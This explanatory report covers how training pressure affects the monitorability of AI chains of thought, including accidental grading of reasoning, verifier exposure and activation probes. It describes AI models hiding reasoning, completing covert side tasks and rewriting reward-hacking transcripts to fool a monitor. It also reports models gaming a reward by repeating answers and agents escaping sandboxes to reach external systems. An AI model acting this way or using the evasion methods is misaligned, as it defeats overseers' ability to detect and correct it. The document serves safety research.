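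OpenAI may already have evidence against the example about goals. If a model mentioned seeking power once in a thousand trajectories, staff or automated monitors might well have noticed. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimates a probability of perhaps 3% that grading suppressed statements of this general kind.

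That would be a loss even if the model never did anything harmful, because developers would have missed evidence about its goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit both the goals and the tendency not to mention them. But Redwood Research thinks the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to take a damaging action. In this example, the grading interferes more with learning the model's goals than with catching harmful actions.

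### What Anthropic concluded about Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it does not know whether the accidental exposure significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

The most notable change was on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being noticed. On attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models. On a similar internal test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. When evaluators told models to protect a password over a long conversation, none could do so reliably, and Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview may be better at controlling its chain of thought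 during a covert task, but still has little ability to do so.

The increase on SHADE-Arena can't be attributed to the exposed chains, because Mythos Preview is also more capable than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's comparison model, and the same technical error had affected both. As with GPT-5.4 Instant, repeating the training would be more informative.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview hides information in the wording of its chains of thought. Anthropic fine-tuned the model for the test, then replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and performance did not drop. This suggests that the model was not relying on a hidden code when solving those problems. It does not rule out omissions from the reasoning, since a paraphrase of an incomplete chain of thought is also incomplete.

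Anthropic therefore accepts that a chain may leave out important information, and claims only that the model probably cannot then use the chain for sophisticated reasoning about that information. As with Astra, this limit would protect mainly against complex covert tasks. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case for its models does not depend much on monitorable chains, which makes the error less damaging to that case.

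Another Anthropic test gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps a model evade detection. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt, the model reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks rated below severe. Anthropic does not train against this monitor and considers the second test unrealistically adversarial. Accidental grading provides only a score for each attempt, which is much less feedback, but it can do so over a very large number of attempts.

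### Other reasons the chains may have changed

Even if accidental grading did no harm, these models' chains of thought may have lost information for other reasons. Developers train later models on transcripts from earlier ones, which can pass on habits of omission. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview began with supervised training on such transcripts, and that its lineage includes models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also used chains of thought to filter some of this data. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in the responses users see, so rewarding pleasant responses could change how it reasons in private.

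Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into their chains than OpenAI's do, and it attributes most of the difference to this kind of indirect pressure and little to the accidents. The review of OpenAI's post makes a similar point and adds that spillover from rewards on outputs may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. If so, preventing similar accidents would remove one source of damage but not be enough to keep chains monitorable.

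The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability also has several possible causes. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that OpenAI researchers studied the company's models from GPT-5 to Astra and linked less transparent reasoning to greater capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. Longer chains of reasoning are easier to monitor and can make a smaller model competitive with a larger one, but they take more computation to produce. A lower score for a new model is therefore poor evidence of accidental grading unless developers can hold these other factors constant.

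### Auditing a reward by changing only the chain

The incidents are much stronger evidence about the companies' processes than about how the errors affected their models. After the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained more models with a different fault that exposed their chains of thought to the reward. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training environments independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking that every environment kept the chain of thought hidden.

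A simple check is to inspect random samples of the exact input the reward code receives. Redwood Research estimates that 100 samples would probably have revealed the 8% error if the inspector knew to look for chains of thought. The table gives the chance of drawing at least one exposed sample for each published share.

| Error | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
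|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

These figures assume that every episode is equally likely to be sampled. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated near the end of training, so inspecting more samples from that stage would have improved the odds of finding it. Redwood Research suggests sampling late training more heavily because it may have a particularly strong influence on the final model.

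For larger samples, it proposes an automatic test. A program changes only the chain of thought in a finished trajectory, keeping the model's actions and final output the same, and recalculates the reward. If the reward does not depend on the chain, it should not change. Language model graders may give different scores to the same text, so the program has to score each version several times and check whether the difference between versions is larger than this variation.

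The choice of edit determines which problems the test can find. Suppose a grader gives a trajectory an average of 7 out of 10 with either the original reasoning or a harmless paraphrase, but an average of 4 when the sentence "I will copy the expected results" is added. The grader penalises disclosure, but a test that used only paraphrases would have missed it. The program would need to insert statements of that kind to find the problem in the power-seeking example.

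The test can also miss weak effects. If a grader changes its score by one point in 1% of cases, always in the same direction, the average changes by only 0.01 points. If repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of one point, an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level would require about 157,000 pairs of scores. Inspecting the grader's input can reveal such a fault more easily, because the chain of thought is visible there no matter how little it affects the score.

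Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch such faults before training would have taken about two weeks. Redwood is guessing from outside the company, but OpenAI's scan of its own earlier training runs shows that automatic detection is practical.

A process reward model (PRM) would fail this audit because it is designed to score the chain. The accidental cases are therefore weak evidence that training against one is safe. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, and its scores depended little, if at all, on their chains. When a developer uses a PRM throughout training, every trajectory it scores puts optimization pressure on the chain, and the chain can account for most of the difference in reward.

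## Whether to keep verifiers out of the training loop

The main argument for keeping verifiers out of training is that training against a verifier can make its approval less informative. This can happen even when the training improves the model's reasoning.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 chains, of which 200 are unsound. A verifier passes 95% of the sound chains and 20% of the unsound ones. Training the policy against this verifier halves the number of unsound chains, but it also teaches the policy to write the remaining ones so that 90% of them pass.

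| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound chains | 200 | 100 |
| Sound chains that pass | 760 | 855 |
| Unsound chains that pass | 40 | 90 |
| Share of passed chains that are unsound | 5% | 9.5% |
| Share of failed chains that are unsound | 80% | 18% |

Anyone who uses the answers without checking them is better off after training, since the policy makes half as many errors. But someone who acts only on chains that pass will accept 90 unsound ones instead of 40. A pass used to raise the probability that a chain was sound from 80% to 95%, but now raises it only from 90% to 90.5%. A failure is also much weaker evidence that a chain is unsound, because most failing chains are now sound.

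The developers could easily overestimate the improvement. If they assumed that the verifier still made errors at its old rates, they would infer from the new pass rate of 94.5% that fewer than 1% of the chains were unsound, when the true figure is 10%.

Suppose the developers kept a second verifier, with the same initial error rates, out of training. It passes 855 sound chains and 20 unsound ones, so only 2.3% of the chains it passes are unsound. The developers get the better policy and still have a working check. This depends on the two verifiers having different flaws. If 55% of the unsound chains also got past the held-out verifier, 6% of the chains it passed would be unsound.

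Training against a verifier can make it a less reliable test of validity if it has flaws that the policy can learn to exploit. A verifier that never passed an unsound chain of reasoning would stay reliable, because training could not teach the policy to fool it. The loss of reliability should be much smaller for a program that checks multiplication than for a language model that judges arguments.

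Lost disclosures are harder to make up for. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are guesses and the policy admits to 160 of them. Of the 840 answers without an admission, 40 are guesses, or about 5%. Training against a verifier that gives guesses low scores might cut the admissions to 20 without changing how often the policy guesses. Then 180 of the 980 answers without an admission are guesses, or about 18%. Even an independent verifier cannot recover the missing admissions by reading the same chains. The developers would need intervention tests, evidence from inside the model, or a checkpoint from before this training.

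### Degrees of exposure

Developers can use a verifier's scores only to measure a model, directly as a training reward, or in several ways in between. These uses differ in how much the scores influence the model the verifier will later measure.

| Use of the scores | What the scores change | Is the verifier still held out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The weights, at every update | No |
| Filtering training data | The weights, through the chains the model imitates | No |
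| Choosing a checkpoint | Which saved version becomes the final model | No, though the influence is small |
| Best-of-N selection at use | Which chain the user receives | Yes for the policy, no for the selected chains |
| Redesign after reading results | The reward or data in the next run | Yes for the finished run, only partly for the next |

Filtering can only select from chains that the policy has already written, so one round of it does not search for new exploits. But fine-tuning on the selected chains makes any exploit that passed the filter more common. Repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning begin to resemble reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward.

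Using a verifier to choose among 20 checkpoints passes on at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, far less than millions of rewards can. The chosen checkpoint's score is still too high on average. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good and the verifier's measurement of each has an independent error of about one point, the best score will exceed the true value by about 1.9 points on average. Choosing by the training verifier's score is much worse. In the run by Cheng and colleagues that ended in replies such as "Thank you.", the PRM's reward kept rising as accuracy collapsed, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have picked a broken model.

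Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the verifier can still be used to evaluate the policy's unselected outputs. But a high score for the selected chain is weak evidence that its reasoning is sound, because the chain was chosen for its score. The selected outputs can also become training data later. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones. If a verifier chose those outputs, fine-tuning would push the next model toward reasoning that the verifier scores highly, even though nobody used the verifier as a reward.

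Exposure through redesign is the hardest kind to avoid, because measurements are useless if nobody acts on them. Suppose a team trains a model, finds that its reasoning chains disclose too little, changes the reward and tries again. After ten attempts, the team may have found a better reward, or one that happens to suit the test. This risk applies to any test that a model must pass. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Developers could limit the problem by reserving some tests for the final candidate, but those tests lose some of their value each time a result changes the next model.

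### Reasons to train on the reasoning anyway

Critics of a strict rule can point out that process rewards sometimes teach what developers want. For example, training on the exact reward improved the models' explanations of access rules. This is a good argument for using checks that the policy cannot fool, but few tasks have such checks. An exact check can also test the wrong thing. A compiler for a formal language can verify that a statement's syntax is correct, but a policy can pass that check with a theorem that asserts only "true".

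Outcome rewards, the usual alternative, ignore the reasons for an answer, and leaving the chains of thought unrewarded does not keep them informative. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models of about seven billion parameters on three tasks with loopholes in their rewards: short Python programs, hard mathematics problems, and the translation of theorems into Lean 4, a formal language. When only the output was rewarded, the chains for mathematics and Lean came to look like genuine reasoning while the outputs exploited the loophole. A monitor that read the chains became much less accurate.

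Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor reduced the monitor's accuracy further on all three tasks. A separate judge model scored how completely the chains explained their answers, from 0 to 4. Compared with training on the output alone, the monitor's reward raised this score from 0.81 to 1.67 for Python and from 2.13 to 3.27 for mathematics, and left it almost unchanged for Lean. So on two tasks, the chains looked more complete even as they became a worse guide to what the model did. This is strong evidence against using apparent completeness to measure monitorability. It is weaker evidence against PRMs, because this monitor looked for cheating and did not test whether steps followed logically.

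A further objection is that chains lose information even when nobody grades them, through spillover from rewards on outputs and through training on earlier models' text. For this reason, Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the rule. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds other causes. Models that predict text better after pretraining, and models with some changes in architecture, can reason better without a chain. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. The ability to reason without a chain and control over the chain are both imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more intelligent.

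So a rule against grading chains is not enough to keep them informative, but it can still help, because direct pressure adds to the other effects. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the monitor's reward did further damage even where the output reward had already caused some. If chains are losing information for several reasons at once, developers also have a greater need for a measurement that training has not distorted.

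A post on an AI safety forum, *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness*, makes a different argument, that training the chain of thought could bring a model's reasoning into line with its behaviour. Some models reason in the voice of the assistant that the user meets, while others reason like a detached planner working out what the assistant ought to say. When a good action follows from the assistant's own reasons, training may reinforce those reasons, but when it follows from the planner's calculations, training may reinforce only skill at predicting what good behaviour looks like. A company that wanted a robust character might therefore train the chain to sound like the assistant.

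The post's author calls this story "handwavy" and does not recommend the practice. The evidence is thin. The author thinks Claude models have a more robust character than OpenAI's, and that this may be partly because Claude's chains of thought read more like the assistant. But the two companies' training differs in many other ways, and OpenAI staff told the author that their models have a fairly robust character without this similarity.

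Training the chain would also remove a way to test whether character training generalises. The post describes an alternative in which developers train the character only on outputs, then check whether it also appears in the chain, which would show that the training had generalised. If developers had directly rewarded chains for sounding like the assistant, hearing the assistant's voice there would reveal very little about the model's motives. The author is not optimistic about this alternative, because OpenAI's models seem to carry little of their trained character into their chains. If the character did carry over fully, it would also reshape the chain, which might raise the same concerns as grading it.

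### Graders that see only the output

A grader that never sees a model's chain of thought cannot directly penalise a disclosure in it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the accompanying guidelines include blind grading, under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach models to evade monitoring of it.

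A step-level verifier could score a separate worked solution instead of the model's chain. The model would reason in a private chain and then write the solution for the user. In the circle problem, the solution would earn its reward for completing the squares correctly, and the chain could still mention the note with the leaked answer. Users would get an argument they could check, and monitors would still have a chain that no verifier had scored. However, the solution might have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and spillover could make the chain resemble the solution over time.

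Blind grading leaves open what developers should do when a chain reveals cheating. Suppose a monitor finds the statement "I will copy the expected results" during a coding run. The developers have at least three options:

- They can lower the reward for that response, which penalises the disclosure along with the cheating.
- They can drop the response from training. This is a form of filtering, and responses that cheat without saying so still earn their full reward.
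- They can repair the test so that copied results fail. Cheating then stops paying whether or not the chain mentions it.

Developers can use the chain as evidence for repairing the test without making the reward depend on it. In the earlier example, the shortcut earned 1.0 and honest work earned 0.6 on average, so reducing the shortcut's reward to zero would remove the incentive to take it. Repair benefits the chain most if developers can find the fault from a few disclosures and fix it for every response. It helps less if they can find only the faults that models mention, because the remaining faults will favour models that mention less.

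According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. A blind grader can do this only if it recognises the exploit from the model's actions and output. That will often be possible when a program rewrites its own tests. It will be harder when a business decision, such as the choice between two suppliers, rests on an undisclosed reason, because the output may look the same with or without that reason.

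### Separate verifiers for training and measurement

Developers who want the benefits of a process reward can train on one verifier and evaluate the model with another. How well this works depends on how the two differ. Two process reward models that share a base model and training labels may overrate the same reasoning chains, so a different kind of check is usually more informative than a second verifier of the same kind.

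Anwar and colleagues kept one test out of the reward in their Python task. Each program earned its reward by passing two tests that the policy could see, and the researchers used a third, hidden test to find programs written only to pass the visible ones. For Lean, no test of meaning is both easy to run and reliable, so they used a language model to judge whether each formal statement matched the original theorem. These judgments are still separate from the reward, but they contain errors of their own.

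Developers can also check a sample by hand, which can take surprisingly few expert labels. In the example of the 1,000 chains, training raised the unsound share of passing chains from 5% to 9.5%. Developers who knew the old rate would need labels for roughly 225 passing chains to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fresh samples as training continued, because an estimate from the start of a run describes chains that the policy may no longer produce.

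An audit before training, like the one that measures selection error, can find a flaw while it is still easy to fix, but only if the audited texts happen to trigger it. The audit can therefore supplement a held-out verifier but not replace one.

Developers can also make the training verifier pessimistic, so that it withholds credit in doubtful cases. Suppose a stricter verifier passes 80% of sound chains and 5% of unsound ones. Before training, it would pass 640 sound chains and 10 unsound ones from the original 1,000, so only 1.5% of the passed chains would be unsound. But it would also reject 160 sound chains instead of 40, and using those rejections as a reward signal would discourage good reasoning. The experiments with an exact reward give this approach some support. Random noise that lowered scores did less damage than optimistic verifiers in the replication, though not in the original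 runs.

A more pessimistic verifier could also make concealment worse. It would probably penalise admitted guesses more heavily, which would increase the reward for leaving them out unless the developers exempted them from the penalty.

### Rewarding chains that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding chains that make the model's output more predictable, without judging the quality of the text. The target is I(A; C | P), the information that the chain C adds about the output A once the prompt P is known. If this is zero, reading the chain cannot help a monitor predict the output better than it could from the prompt alone.

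GRPO already samples several chains for each prompt, which makes the quantity easy to estimate. For each response, the bonus is:

bonus = log(probability of the output given its own chain) − log(average probability of that output over all the chains in the group)

Suppose a group has four chains. One output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the bonus is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the bonus would be zero. We would expect this if the model copied 25π from a note regardless of what it wrote in its chain, but also if all four chains derived 25π correctly, so the bonus cannot distinguish these cases.

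More information about the output does not always help a monitor. If Y is the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating, the total splits into two parts:

I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | P, Y)

Only the part with Y on its own helps the monitor detect cheating. A chain that includes the names of a program's variables raises the total by making the program more predictable, but it may contain no information about whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore prove that a positive total is necessary but not sufficient for the chain to help a monitor.

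The results were good on two tasks and weaker on the third. The researchers added the bonus to a reward that also included the monitor, so the policy was still under pressure to look honest. The policy stopped cheating during training on the Python task and never started on the mathematics task, and the monitor remained accurate on both. In Lean, the policy cheated less than without the bonus but did not stop, and the monitor did not retain its accuracy as well. This may be because the estimated information had little connection to the monitor's accuracy on that task under any of the rewards. Of the three reward designs, this one received the highest completeness scores from the judge on every task, at 2.60 for Python, 3.33 for mathematics and 2.47 for Lean.

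A policy could try to earn the bonus by stating its answer repeatedly in the chain. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the much larger gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and in some runs told the model about the reward.

| Reward and prompt | Accuracy | Estimated information | Chains that state the answer at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, ordinary prompt | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% |
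| With the bonus, ordinary prompt | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% |
| With the bonus, told that predictable answers earn more | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% |
| With the bonus, told how the estimate works | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% |

Gaming seems to have been more common than Anwar and colleagues conclude from a judge model that found deliberate attempts in only about 1% of responses. When the prompt said that predictable answers earn more, more than half of the chains repeated the answer, and the estimated information was 26% higher than with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt explained how the estimate works, about a quarter did, and the estimated information was 14% higher. The judge counted attempts it could recognise as intentional, but a policy can drift into repeating answers without stating a plan to. The lower accuracy with the ordinary prompt is also a concern, although it did not appear with the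 other two prompts and so may not be a general effect of the method.

The bonus rewards chains that predict the output, but faithfulness also depends on what led to the chain. In the two-supplier example, a model might choose the brother's company because of the email, then write a chain about delivery times that ends by recommending it. The chain would predict the output almost perfectly and could earn a large bonus. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation written to fit an answer can satisfy their condition, and that their analysis may not extend to monitoring how the model computed its answer.

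### Probes as a separate check

Information that no longer appears in a model's text may still be detectable in its activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as responses in which the model cheated and responses in which it did not.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) tested probes on open models that kept cheating even though their chains of thought had come to look harmless to a text monitor. Probes that read the activations while the model wrote its reasoning still caught most of the cheating, so the activations contained information that the written reasoning left out. The study also found that when a model cheated, its internal representations during the reasoning diverged from those during the answer, which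 could provide another warning sign.

These results make probes a promising complement to text monitors, but high recall is useful only with a low false alarm rate, since a probe that flagged every response would also catch all the cheating. Probes also need reliable labels. In a test environment, researchers can check which responses exploited the loophole. For answers that depend on a leaked note, they would first have to remove the note and see which answers changed. If they labelled responses only by whether the prompt contained a note, the probe would learn to detect the note's presence, which is already visible in the prompt.

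Using a probe as a reward would put it under the same optimisation pressure as any other verifier. The policy might change its behaviour, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. A probe is most useful as a separate check if developers keep it out of the reward.

OpenAI already uses probes to monitor its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token the model writes and flag concerning activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the probes "Layer 0" and describes a reviewer model and an investigative agent that come after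 them.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results for the whole system. OpenAI replayed its records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model reached the live internet during training, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. The September result is the better evidence, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July incident and knew what the replay contained. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed.

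### What AI companies have committed to

*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* states that OpenAI still aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, even after discovering that it had accidentally graded some. The company would expect enough pressure from such grading to reduce monitorability, and it is working on better processes to prevent further accidents. Anthropic has described a similar aim for its recent models, with similar lapses.

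The policy did not prevent the fall in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. The Stack quotes the model card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so shorter responses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the tests included ordinary conditions as well as attempts to make the model evade monitoring, so the fall is not limited to cases where evaluators encourage evasion.

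OpenAI has responded by relying on more than the chain. Its safety overview for Astra describes alignment (training the model to behave as intended) as "the primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also calls for ways to audit alignment using evidence beyond the chain. This is reasonable if chains provide weaker evidence, but it makes the tests used to establish alignment more important, and developers can overuse those as training targets too.

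The case for preserving chains of thought has support across companies. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper does not commit their employers to a training policy.

A rule about graders would also not address other causes, such as model architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's architecture, which reuses the same layers to do more computation between written words, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard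 for monitorability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of OpenAI's claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements the company signed on 16 November with four independent assessors. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models' internal workings during training.

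Apollo will have access to training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, which should let it look for exposure that a published score cannot reveal. It plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any omission affects its conclusions. The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.
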